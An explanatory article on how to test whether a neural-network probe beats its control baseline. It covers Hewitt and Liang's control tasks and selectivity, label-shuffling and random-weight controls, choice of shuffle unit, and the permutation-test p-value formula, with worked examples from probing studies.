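# Statistical inference on the gap between a probe's result and its control baseline

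## What is the gap between a probe and its control?

A probe is a small supervised model that learns to predict some property of an input, such as whether a word is a noun, from the numbers a larger neural network computes while processing that input. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network holds internally. A probe's score means little by itself, because a flexible enough probe can score well for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. Researchers therefore run a control, which repeats the procedure with one part randomised, and report the difference between the two scores, called the gap. The gap contains measurement error, and a small gap may be due to error alone.

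### Activations, layers and probes

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers using weights fixed during training, then passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every token of a text (a word or a piece of one) has its own list of numbers, or vector, and each layer adds its output to the vector it receives (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Partway through the network, the vector for "bank" reflects the surrounding sentence as well as the word, but nobody can tell what the vector contains just by looking at its numbers.

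Suppose researchers want to know whether the activations at some layer carry parts of speech. They run a few thousand sentences through the network, record the vector for each word at that layer, and pair each vector with the tag that a human annotator gave the word. The network itself stays frozen. The probe trains on these pairs. In its simplest form, the linear probe, it computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

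where h is the activation vector, W and b are weights the probe learns, and g turns the raw scores into a probability for each tag. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe puts one or more non-linear hidden layers between the vector and the prediction, so it can fit more intricate relations.

Any classifier can memorise its training examples to some degree, so researchers train the probe on part of the data and test it on the rest. The share of test items it labels correctly is its held-out accuracy, which is what people usually mean by a probe's score.

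### Two explanations for a high score

In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Answering this requires a baseline. One baseline is the score from always guessing the most common label, but a probe can beat it for two different reasons. The activations may carry the property in a form the probe picks up, or the probe may have learned the task itself from the labelled examples, using whatever else the activations contain.

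Testing a probe on held-out data does not distinguish these two cases. If the vectors preserve the whole sentence, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough examples can learn any task that could be learned from the raw text. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a plain-language essay on the research described below, compares this to training a classifier to recognise objects in a camera's pictures. The classifier's success does not show that the camera learned to recognise objects.

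The essay also gives a toy example of a language with three parts of speech, Q, R and S, and a network whose activations don't distinguish R from S. A probe given only the network's own categories must confuse the two. But if the activations also contain the identity of each word, as real activations generally do, the probe can memorise which words are R and which are S, and it will score as though the network had made the distinction. The memorised list also works on the held-out sentences, because the same words appear in them.

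### The control task

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by this kind of memorising. The method relies on the distinction between a word type, the word in the abstract, and a word token, one occurrence of it. The sentence "the cat saw the dog" has five tokens but four types, because "the" occurs twice. For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure is as follows.

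1. Keep the label set of the real task, here 45 tags.
2. For each word type in the vocabulary, draw one tag at random, independently of every other type. Hewitt and Liang drew tags in proportion to their real frequency, so common tags stayed common.
3. Give every token of that type the tag it drew, regardless of context. If "run" draws the tag for adjectives, then "run" is an adjective in every sentence, in the training data and the held-out data alike.
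4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations with these labels, and measure its held-out accuracy.

The network cannot have learned these tags in advance, because they come from a random draw that has nothing to do with language. A probe can get them right only by working out from the vector which word it is looking at and recalling the tag that word drew. Even perfect recall has a ceiling. For a word that never occurred in training the probe can only guess, so the best attainable accuracy is the share of held-out tokens whose type did occur in training, plus chance success on the others. (Other controls keep the true labels and randomise the network's weights.)

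Hewitt and Liang named the resulting gap selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

High selectivity means the probe does much better on real tags than on arbitrary ones. When selectivity is low, the probe could have reached much of its accuracy on the real tags by memorising words, so that accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

### What Hewitt and Liang found

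They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two recurrent layers, using tagged English sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus. These are three of their part-of-speech results on the first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
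| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are indistinguishable by their accuracy on real tags. The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points over the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points on random ones, so its tiny advantage on real tags may well come from a greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely lowers accuracy on real tags and restores much of the gap between real and random tags. The activations are the same in every row, so selectivity describes a probe and a set of activations together, and one probe's selectivity is a poor guide to another's.

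A property can also be present when the gap is zero or negative, because the control can be easier than the real task. Hewitt and Liang built a second control for predicting which word in a sentence each word grammatically depends on. It randomly gave each word type one of three rules, which attached its tokens to themselves, to the first word or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer, trained on ELMo's representations, scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) studied two sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that selectivity for two measures of grammatical dependency rose steadily during training but was negative at every stage examined. The control labels followed from word identity, which a linear probe reads out easily, while the true labels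 depended more on context.

The comparison can also prevent a false claim. In one experiment, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) probed six language models for task information on a problem about object colours with only about eight possible answers. For one Llama model, the MLP probe scored 0.824 with the true labels and 0.882 with control labels. The control scored at least as high as the real probe in all six models, and without it all six results would have counted as successes.

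Hewitt and Liang's most discussed result compares ELMo's two layers. With a linear probe, the first layer has higher tagging accuracy (97.2 against 96.6), but the second has higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy and the gap therefore support opposite conclusions about which layer better represents parts of speech, so accuracy alone does not settle the question. Hewitt and Liang suggest this happens because the first layer is closer to the input, which makes word identity easier to recover there and leads the probe to rely on it more. The numbers are consistent with this explanation, but *Designing and Interpreting Probes* acknowledges that they do not confirm it.

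Hewitt and Liang do not report how much these figures would vary if the study were run again. The tables contain no intervals, and the text does not state how many random labellings lie behind each control score. They trained ten linear probes and ten MLP probes only for a separate study of the kinds of error each makes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) reran the part-of-speech experiments with an extended version of the original code. For the probe with one large hidden layer, its accuracies imply gaps of 5.0 points on the first layer and 10.3 on the second, where Hewitt and Liang had 4.5 and 8.8. The gap is still larger on the second layer, but the two gaps moved by 0.5 and 1.5 points. This may be partly because Voita and Titov scored their probes on the test set, whereas Hewitt and Liang used the development set, which had also determined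 when training stopped. Shifts of this size would matter a great deal for a gap of two points, though not for one of 26.

### When the gap is small

Suppose a probe for a two-class property correctly labels 560 of 1,000 held-out test items, an accuracy of 0.560. Rerunning the same procedure several times with one ingredient randomised, as a control, gives an average accuracy of 0.520. The gap is 0.040, or 40 items in a thousand.

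One source of doubt is the choice of test items. Another thousand would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how large such differences typically are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and gives the usual formula for an accuracy p on n independent items:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

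With p = 0.560 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.016. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p, here from 0.529 to 0.591. The 95 per cent describes the method rather than any single interval, which either contains the probe's true accuracy (its accuracy over the whole pool) or does not. If many researchers each drew their own test items and computed an interval in this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

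The control average of 0.520 falls outside the interval, but the interval accounts for uncertainty in only the probe's score. It treats 0.520 as exact, although that figure comes from a limited number of control runs, each with its own errors. It also treats the trained probe as fixed, although retraining could produce a slightly different one. Hewitt and Liang's development set has 40,117 tokens, so the standard error on an accuracy of 97.2 per cent is less than a tenth of a percentage point, or somewhat more after allowing for dependence between words in the same sentence. Sampling of test items was not the main uncertainty in their study, and the formula does not measure how far the control score of 71.2 would move under a fresh random labelling.

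A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the test may reject. For a probe and its control, the null hypothesis is that the real case came about in the same way as the controls, meaning that the true labels, or the trained network, gave the probe no advantage over a randomised version. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds, so a small p-value means that the observed score would be unusual under that hypothesis.

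The probability of a score this high depends on what we assume about that world. Pure coin-flipping is the wrong comparison, because the controls themselves average better than a coin. Under it, 560 or more correct answers out of 1,000 would occur less than once in 10,000 attempts. Suppose instead that every control has a true accuracy of exactly 0.520 and that scores vary only because of which test items are sampled. A score of 0.560 or more then has a probability of about 0.006, which most researchers would accept as strong evidence.

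The second assumption is still doubtful, because each control run involves a new random draw and a newly trained probe. If the individual control scores are normally distributed around 0.520 with a standard deviation of 0.030, a score of 0.560 is only one and a third standard deviations above the average, and about one control in eleven would score at least that high by chance, without using the property. The two averages are the same in both calculations, so a reader needs to see how widely the individual control scores spread to tell which calculation applies. A report that gives only the gap omits those scores.

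Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, state that a p-value tests every assumption used to compute it, including the assumption that nobody selected the result for its small p-value. A low p-value shows that at least one of these assumptions fits the data badly, but not which one. It is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.006 does not mean that there is a 0.6 per cent chance that the probe found nothing, because the calculation assumes that it found nothing.

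The mistake is common, even among working researchers and teachers of statistics. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found it in every group, along with misreadings of confidence intervals. Reporting an estimate with its interval reduced some of the errors but left many in place. An interval does still show the size of an effect. For the invented probe, the useful interval would be around the gap of 0.040, and it would have to include the uncertainty in both the controls and the real score.

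## What does each kind of control rule out?

The hypothetical probe scores 0.560 and its controls average 0.520, but the researcher could have produced that 0.520 by shuffling the labels, making up a label for every word, or feeding the sentences to an untrained network. Each procedure removes one part of the experiment and keeps the rest, so each has its own null hypothesis. A probe can therefore beat one control easily and fail to beat another.

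The table lists the main kinds of control. An embedding is the vector a network looks up for a token before any processing, and the blocks are the layers that then transform it.

| Control | What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What a real result well above the controls means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled across items | Which label goes with which activation vector | Activations, label frequencies, probe design | Labels and activations are related somehow |
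| Labels shuffled within groups | The pairing inside each group | All of the above, plus each group's own label frequencies | They are related beyond what group membership explains |
| Random label per word type | The label of each word type | Activations, and the rule that a control label depends only on the word | The probe does better on real labels than on memorised arbitrary ones |
| Fully random weights | Every weight in the network | Architecture, inputs, true labels, probe design | Training made the property easier to decode |
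| Random blocks, trained embeddings | The weights of the blocks only | All of the above, plus the trained embeddings | The trained blocks add something to the embeddings |

### Shuffling labels across items

One control randomly reassigns the existing labels among the activation vectors, so a vector computed from a noun may be labeled as a verb. This changes which label goes with each vector but keeps the label frequencies the same. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) used this control for a linear probe that predicted, from a language model's activations, the correct probabilities for the hidden state of a simple random process. The control refitted the probe with the same settings on shuffled training pairs and scored it on test pairs that had not been shuffled.

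A permutation test repeats this many times, with a new shuffle and a new probe each time. Each shuffle is one control draw, and the scores of all the draws form the null distribution. The researcher ranks the real result among these scores and converts the rank into a p-value. *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017) states the null hypothesis as independence between the data and the labels.

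The ranking is meaningful because of a property called exchangeability. Labels are exchangeable if their joint distribution, given the activations, stays the same under any reordering π:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = P(y_π(1), …, y_π(n)).

If the labels are unrelated to the activations and the items are independent, the true assignment of labels is no more probable than any shuffled one. The real score is then equally likely to take any rank among the shuffled scores, and it would rarely beat nearly all of them. This argument doesn't assume a normal distribution or any other particular distribution, but it does require the real and control probes to go through the same procedure, including tuning. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which probes language models for whether a piece of evidence favours or challenges a causal claim, ran 1,000 shuffles. When it used a search to choose the real probe's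 settings, it repeated the whole search for every shuffle.

Rejecting this null hypothesis shows little, because a network's activations carry its input forward and nearly any property visible in the text will have some relation to them. A part-of-speech probe would usually pass the test even on a network with random weights. So would a probe that exploits an accident of data collection. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model met a benchmark's questions during training. This requires comparing two sets of questions, which may differ in wording as well as in exposure. Shuffling the labels removes both differences, so it cannot show which one the probe detects. The paper therefore requires a second control, the strongest classifier that anyone can build from the surface differences between the sets.

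### Choosing the unit to shuffle

Independence between items is the assumption that probing data violate most often. Tokens from one text share a topic, an author and a context, and sometimes a label. Suppose that the invented probe's 1,000 test items are 25 texts of 40 tokens each, that each text has a single label (such as whether a review is favourable), and that the probe gives every token in a text the same answer. An accuracy of 0.560 then means that the probe got 14 of the 25 texts right. If guessing scores 0.500, tossing a coin for each text would do at least that well about 35 per cent of the time.

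Shuffling the labels token by token can make an ordinary result look significant. Each control then has 1,000 separate chances to be right or wrong, so the control scores cluster around 0.500 with a standard deviation of about 0.016, and a score as high as 0.560 seems to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of occurring. Moving each text's label as a unit gives a standard deviation of 0.100, which puts 0.560 less than one standard deviation above 0.500. The token shuffle is misleading because it creates labellings that could never have occurred, such as reviews that switch from favourable to unfavourable from one word to the next. The text is the right unit to shuffle because texts, unlike tokens, are exchangeable under the null hypothesis.

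The same problem arises in medical data. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) covers recordings of brain activity that researchers cut into many short epochs per participant. When a probe trains on single epochs, the protocol shuffles diagnoses between participants and gives all of a participant's epochs the same new diagnosis. In other analyses, it averages each participant's epochs into one vector. In one such analysis, a probe separating Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia scored 0.670, against an average of 0.517 with shuffled diagnoses. That gap of 0.153 is nearly four times the gap in the invented example, but the shuffled scores had a standard deviation of 0.106, and nine of the 100 shuffles scored at least as high as the true diagnoses.

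Controls need more care when the label changes from token to token within a sequence. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) studied small networks that track a quantity along a sequence: whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, how many brackets are open, or the running product of rearrangements of three objects. Each sequence therefore has a trajectory of labels, one per position. For the control, Jiang gave each sequence the complete trajectory of another sequence and trained a new probe on the result, using ten permutations across three model seeds.

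| Task | Guessing among the labels | Knowing only the position | Range of control averages | Real probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 0.500 | 0.5000 | 0.4980 to 0.5020 | 0.9997 to 1.000 |
| Open brackets | 0.091 | 0.2423 | 0.2415 to 0.2432 | 1.000 |
| Running product | 0.167 | 0.1771 | 0.1747 to 0.1788 | Near 1.000, except 0.9383 in the transformer |

The row for brackets shows why the control has to exchange whole trajectories. With eleven possible depths, blind guessing would score 0.091, but the controls scored about 0.242. Depth depends on position. The first token always opens a bracket and each token changes the depth by one, so the depth is even at every even position. A probe that reads only the position can use this pattern. Exchanging whole trajectories preserves the pattern, so the control score includes the accuracy it provides. A token-by-token shuffle would have erased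 the pattern, and the gap would then have included accuracy that came only from position.

Exchanging trajectories is easy when all the sequences have the same length, as Jiang's do within each set. *Same Evidence, Different Target* uses an alternative that works for groups of unequal size. Each item belongs to a scenario and has one of four labels. The shuffle randomly renames the four labels, one-to-one, separately for each scenario. Items within a scenario that shared a label still share one, but a label no longer has the same meaning across scenarios, so a probe has no general rule to learn.

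### Shuffling within groups

A researcher who suspects that the grouping explains the score can shuffle labels only within each group, which preserves every difference between groups. The null hypothesis is then that labels and activations are independent within each group. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) describes the advantage of this restriction when comparing a classifier's performance on two populations. Exchanging positives only with positives and negatives only with negatives between the populations keeps the test valid even when one has a larger share of positives, whereas an unrestricted exchange would need the shares to be equal.

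In some designs, only the restricted shuffle is valid. *Discriminative calibration* (2023) trains classifiers to detect errors in statistical simulations, using batches of examples that share one simulated dataset. When the null hypothesis holds, a valid test should produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Shuffling labels across batches did not produce such p-values, but the paper proves that shuffling within each batch does. For the EEG diagnoses, the right choice is to shuffle across participants, because all of a participant's epochs have the same diagnosis and shuffling within participants would change nothing.

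Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had a confounder of this kind. A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. They copied the state (the activations) at one token of such a chain into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the copied state "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" otherwise. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the state alone, on 25 reasoning tasks and two models. Because states from the same chain are very similar, they kept all the states from a question in the same part of the data split.

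States from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by detecting a state's position in the chain and predicting the usual success rate there. The within-position control tests this explanation by shuffling the real labels among the states at each position. This preserves each position's exact success rate but randomizes which questions succeed there.

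Mehrafarin and Konstas scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. The real probes averaged 0.836 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B, while the within-position controls averaged 0.552 and 0.532. Position helps, but in LLaMA it accounts for less than a sixth of the real probes' advantage over guessing.

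The gap was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, but sometimes small. On a task about causal judgements, Qwen's probe scored 0.524, only 0.042 above its control, and its score varied between parts of the data with a standard deviation of 0.053. The control shuffles the labels separately at each position. If some questions are easy and recover at many positions, the true labels run in streaks along a chain, and this shuffling breaks up the streaks. The gap therefore rules out position as the explanation, but the probe may still partly detect which questions are easy. Repeating this shuffle many times would also understate how much the score varies by chance, for the same reason as the token shuffle of the reviews.

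Mehrafarin and Konstas avoided this problem in another part of their study. They trained a probe on each task, tested it on every other task, and found that transfer was better between tasks of the same reasoning type (for LLaMA, 0.710 against 0.654 between tasks of different types). This gave 600 pairs of tasks, but pairs that share a task are not independent, so they shuffled the reasoning types among the 25 tasks instead of among the 600 pairs. None of 100,000 shuffles produced so large a difference.

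### Random labels for each word type

Hewitt and Liang's control task does not supply a null distribution for the real task, although it resembles shuffling. It would do so only if, under the null hypothesis, the real tags were another draw from the process that generates the control tags. They are not, because a control task always gives a word the same tag, whereas in English "run" is sometimes a verb and sometimes a noun. This difference is visible in the labels alone, without a probe or a network. Ranking the real accuracy among the accuracies on a hundred control tasks would therefore test a hypothesis already known to be false, and a small p-value would carry no information about the activations.

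The two tasks also differ in difficulty. Real tags can be easier to predict because they follow patterns that extend to words outside the probe's training data, while arbitrary tags do not. But the control can also be the easier task, as the negative gaps for grammatical dependencies showed.

The control task measures how well a given probe can memorise arbitrary facts about words from given activations, and its structure is essential to this. Hewitt and Liang contrast their tasks with completely random ones, in which every example gets its own label and nothing the probe learns would carry over to new data. With such labels, the linear probe and the probe with 1,000 hidden units would both do about as well as guessing on held-out tokens. Only the type-level labels could reveal the 21.6 points by which the larger probe was better at memorising. Repeating a control task with new random tags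 is still useful because it shows how much the measured capacity depends on the random assignment, but it does not yield a p-value for the real task.

Mehrafarin and Konstas built the equivalent for positions, which they call the origin control. It gives all states at a given position the same random label, drawn to match the overall success rate. These controls averaged 0.615 for LLaMA and 0.599 for Qwen, above the within-position controls in both models, because position completely determines an origin label. A probe that could read the position perfectly would score 1.0 on the origin control, but in the within-position control the same reading would give it only the odds of success. The gap is therefore smaller against the origin control (0.221 compared with 0.284 for LLaMA). Neither figure corrects the other, because the origin control compares the real task with memorising positions,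 while the within-position control removes the effect of position from the real task.

### Networks with random weights

None of these controls changes the network. Randomising the network's weights tests whether training contributed to the probe's result. The inputs and true labels stay the same, and the null hypothesis is that the probe performs no better on the trained network's activations than on those of a network with the same architecture and random weights.

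Parra (2026) points out in *Language, Not Code Abstraction* that an untrained transformer still has a tokeniser, information about word order, access to earlier tokens and many random non-linear features, and that the researcher then fits a readout on top. Parra trained small language models on English stories or on computer code and measured how well their activations predicted people's brain responses to sentences. On one set of recordings, the average correlation was 0.069 for the code models and 0.122 for the story models. Networks with random weights reached 0.064, so training on code had added almost nothing, even though both trained results look like evidence of something brain-like when compared with zero. Parra therefore treats the random networks as a reference for what training adds and warns against reading them as a chance level.

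*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) also found above-chance scores in untrained models, in a search for features that single dimensions of a network can detect. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5, untrained versions of three language models scored between 0.603 and 0.679, and the trained versions between 0.763 and 0.844. The paper's explanation for the untrained scores is that tokens with similar embeddings remain similar after passing through random layers.

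A probe that scores no better on a trained network than on a random one may be unable to detect what training changed. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that had learned to assemble drug-like molecules. For drug-likeness, the probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy, and the two scores never differed by more than 0.036 for any property. But only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had changed something. The paper concludes that its probes were insensitive to that change, and that nobody should cite them as evidence of learned chemistry.

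"Random weights" also covers more than one null hypothesis. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses two kinds of untrained network. In one, only the weight matrices inside the blocks are random, and the factors that rescale activations between steps keep their usual starting value of 1. In the other, those factors are random too. Researchers also have to choose the spread of the random weights, which is 0.02 by default for these models. A researcher who reports a gap over a random network therefore has to report how that network was initialized.

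Both families keep the trained input embeddings, which matters more than their other details because embeddings learn a great deal during training. With the embeddings kept, the gap isolates what the trained blocks contribute. If they were randomised too, a gap would show that training helped somewhere, but it might have helped only the embeddings. Hewitt and Liang ran a comparison of this kind by placing an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy on the untrained network and 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer. A probe with a hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the untrained network, at 97.1 per cent against 97.0.

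The untrained-network control alone suggests that ELMo's second layer adds almost no information about parts of speech. The control task does show a difference, since the linear probe's selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes reach the same accuracy in different ways. They think a probe on the untrained network identifies the word and assigns its usual tag, while a probe on the second layer, where word identity is harder to recover, must use something the network learned.

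### Three tests against 100 random networks

Most studies with random weights use one or a few random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the comparison a full hypothesis test in three probing experiments, each with 100 randomised networks as the null distribution. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which the standard analysis of brain scans found apparently significant activity in a dead salmon that had been shown photographs of people.

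The sentiment experiment used BERT, a language model from 2018. A linear probe classified 1,000 sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, using the average of a layer's activations over each sentence. The probe beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish BERT from its randomised copies at any of them. A likely reason is that the average of many word vectors, even random ones, still records roughly which words occurred, and words such as "awful" indicate the sentiment. The gap between BERT and the random networks was larger at the later layers, so a test with more sentences might have found a difference there.

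The part-of-speech probes used single tokens from 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as in earlier research, and only in those layers was it significantly higher than in the random networks. The effects were also much smaller than when measured against a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. The paper cautions that this does not mean the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the token embeddings, and random layers preserve it. The test measures what the trained network adds, and at most layers that addition was too small to detect.

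The third experiment kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and randomised its blocks. The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. It was scored by R-squared, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the predictions account for. The embeddings alone gave about 0.45. Randomised blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained blocks raised the embeddings' score slightly. By the final layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations of the null distribution above the randomised ones.

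That last figure shows beyond reasonable doubt that the probe recovers the geography of place names better from trained blocks than from random ones. The gap was modest, but it was many standard deviations wide because the 100 random networks gave nearly identical scores. Most of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings. If the experiment had randomised the embeddings too, the gap would have combined the effects of training them and training the blocks, with no way to separate the two.

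The paper lists other ways to build a random network for comparison, such as resetting one block at a time or using checkpoints from partway through training, and stresses that different nulls test different things. Another listed option, randomly rotating the activations, is nearly useless for the probes discussed here. A linear probe can undo the rotation by rotating its own weights, so its score would hardly change and the real result could never beat the control. Rotations are informative only for methods that treat individual dimensions as meaningful.

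### Does control accuracy measure only the probe?

Selectivity rests on the idea that a network cannot contain random labels, so that success on a control task must be the probe's own doing. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where this reasoning breaks down. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier. It places a learned sequence of vectors in front of the input and lets the language model, here GPT-2, produce the label itself. These are their accuracies for part-of-speech tags, in per cent:

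| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the network with random weights, prompting barely improves on always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.58. By that standard, prompting is the most trustworthy of the three methods because it learns the least on its own, yet it is the least trustworthy by selectivity. Li and colleagues traced the conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. This accuracy fell for all three methods when a GPT-2 with random weights replaced the trained one, from 69.58 to 45.71 for the MLP probe and from 74.48 to 7.66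 for prompting. The trained network evidently makes it easier to tell words apart, which raises the control score.

The objection is right that the probe should not be credited with the entire control score, but this matters more for some uses of selectivity than for others. Of the two ordinary probes, the linear one has higher selectivity and also scores lower on the random network, so the two measures agree. They disagree about prompting, where the learned vectors change what GPT-2 computes, so the trained network does much of the memorising. Selectivity is therefore still a reasonable guide for choosing between probes that read the same frozen activations.

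Comparisons between layers or between networks are less reliable. Selectivity can rise because a layer represents parts of speech better or because word identity is harder to read from it, and the gap looks the same in both cases. ELMo's second layer, for example, had higher selectivity only because its control accuracy was lower. Readers can see this only if researchers report both accuracies as well as the gap.

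## How many control draws become a p-value?

A significance test needs many draws of a control whose null hypothesis fits the question. If the draws are shuffles of the labels, the test is the permutation test described earlier. If each draw is a new simulation under the null hypothesis, such as a network with new random weights, statisticians call it a Monte Carlo test. Both tests use the same steps and formula.

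### The procedure

1. Fix the whole pipeline in advance: the layer, the probe's design, the preprocessing, the rule for choosing settings, the way of splitting the data, and the score.
2. Run the pipeline on the real case and record its score, S₀.
3. Randomise the ingredient that the control is meant to randomise.
4. Train a new probe from scratch on the result and score it exactly as in step 2. If S₀ is the average of five runs, each control score must also be the average of five runs.
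5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 B times, with a new randomisation each time, to get S₁, …, S_B.
6. Count b, the number of control scores at least as high as S₀, and compute

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

The formula treats the real result as one of B + 1 scores. The numerator includes a 1 because S₀ is at least as high as itself. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, examined the label-shuffling version for classifiers in general. Computational biologists were already using it widely by then.

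*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies the procedure to Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that answered 42 of 100 prompts about conflicting values with a clarifying question or a similar detour. A linear probe used the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict which prompts would get such a response. Each activation vector had 8,192 numbers, so with only 100 examples a probe could fit its training data perfectly whatever the labels were. The study therefore used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the items into five parts and tests on each part a probe trained on the other four. A second cross-validation inside the training parts chose the penalty on large weights. At each layer examined, the study also shuffled the labels 200 times and repeated the whole procedure after each shuffle. The best layer reached a balanced accuracy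 (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.866. From layer 16 onward, the real score was higher than all 200 control scores, which gives p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

### The invented probe among 99 controls

Suppose the researcher with the score of 0.560 draws 99 controls. Their scores average 0.520, with a standard deviation of 0.025, and five of them are 0.560 or higher. Then

p = (1 + 5) / (99 + 1) = 0.06.

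If the null hypothesis held, a real result would rank this high in at most 6 per cent of such studies. The result narrowly misses the conventional threshold of 0.05. If one of those five controls had scored 0.559, the p-value would have been 0.05, which is only slightly stronger evidence against the null hypothesis.

The words "at least as high" matter because accuracy on 1,000 items moves in steps of 0.001, so ties are common. If two of the five controls scored exactly 0.560, counting only the strictly higher ones would lower p to 0.04. In the extreme case, a probe learns nothing and always gives the most common label, so every shuffle leaves its accuracy unchanged and all the scores tie. Counting only higher scores would give this probe the smallest p-value the test can produce, while counting ties gives p = 1.

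### Why the rank is a valid p-value

A p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that p ≤ α is at most α for every threshold α. A researcher who rejects at 0.05 then has at most a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis. The proof of validity assumes only that the B + 1 scores are exchangeable.

For each score Sᵢ, let Rᵢ be the number of scores, itself included, that are at least as high. The p-value is then R₀/(B + 1). For any whole number k, at most k of the scores can have Rᵢ ≤ k. The lowest of these scores has a count of at most k, and that count includes all the others because they are at least as high.

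Exchangeability gives each of the B + 1 scores the same probability of qualifying. These probabilities add up to the expected number of qualifying scores, which is at most k, so each of them is at most k/(B + 1). Let k be the largest whole number that does not exceed α(B + 1). Then

P(p ≤ α) = P(R₀ ≤ k) ≤ k/(B + 1) ≤ α.

Ties do not invalidate the p-value, because tied scores count one another, which can only raise p. *Full Conformal Prediction under Stochastic Non-Conformity Measure* (2026) has a lemma of this kind for any ordering that allows ties, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) relies on the same fact. Both concern conformal prediction, a method for attaching guaranteed error rates to predictions. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) states that a permutation test is valid for any statistic as long as the data are exchangeable.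 The score can therefore be accuracy or AUROC, regardless of how well the probe performs.

With random networks, exchangeability follows directly from the null hypothesis, under which the trained network's score is one more draw from the same distribution as the control scores. Exchangeability is less obvious with shuffles, because every control starts from the true labels. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) explains that, under the null hypothesis, the true labelling is a random pick from all the arrangements of those labels, and shuffling it produces further random picks from the same collection. This works if the permitted shuffles form a group, meaning that leaving the labels unchanged is permitted, any permitted shuffle can be undone by another, and two in succession are equivalent to a single permitted shuffle. Hemerik and Goeman argue that an earlier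 proof in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) was incomplete because it treated the permutation test as a Monte Carlo test and never mentioned this condition.

Some biologists have broken this condition by using "balanced" shuffles, which move exactly half of each class into the other to scramble the labels thoroughly. These shuffles don't form a group, because doing the same swap twice restores the original labels, which are not a balanced shuffle of themselves. Every control labelling is balanced against the true one, but two controls need not be balanced against each other, so the true labels are not interchangeable with the controls. Hemerik and Goeman (2020), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, warn that such a test tends to reject true null hypotheses far too often. A researcher who throws out shuffles that happen to leave many labels in place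 breaks the same condition.

### What goes wrong without the added 1

Several textbooks instead recommend b/B, the share of controls that score at least as high as the real result. Phipson and Smyth showed that this makes the test too lenient, even though b/B is an unbiased estimate of the probability that a control reaches the real score.

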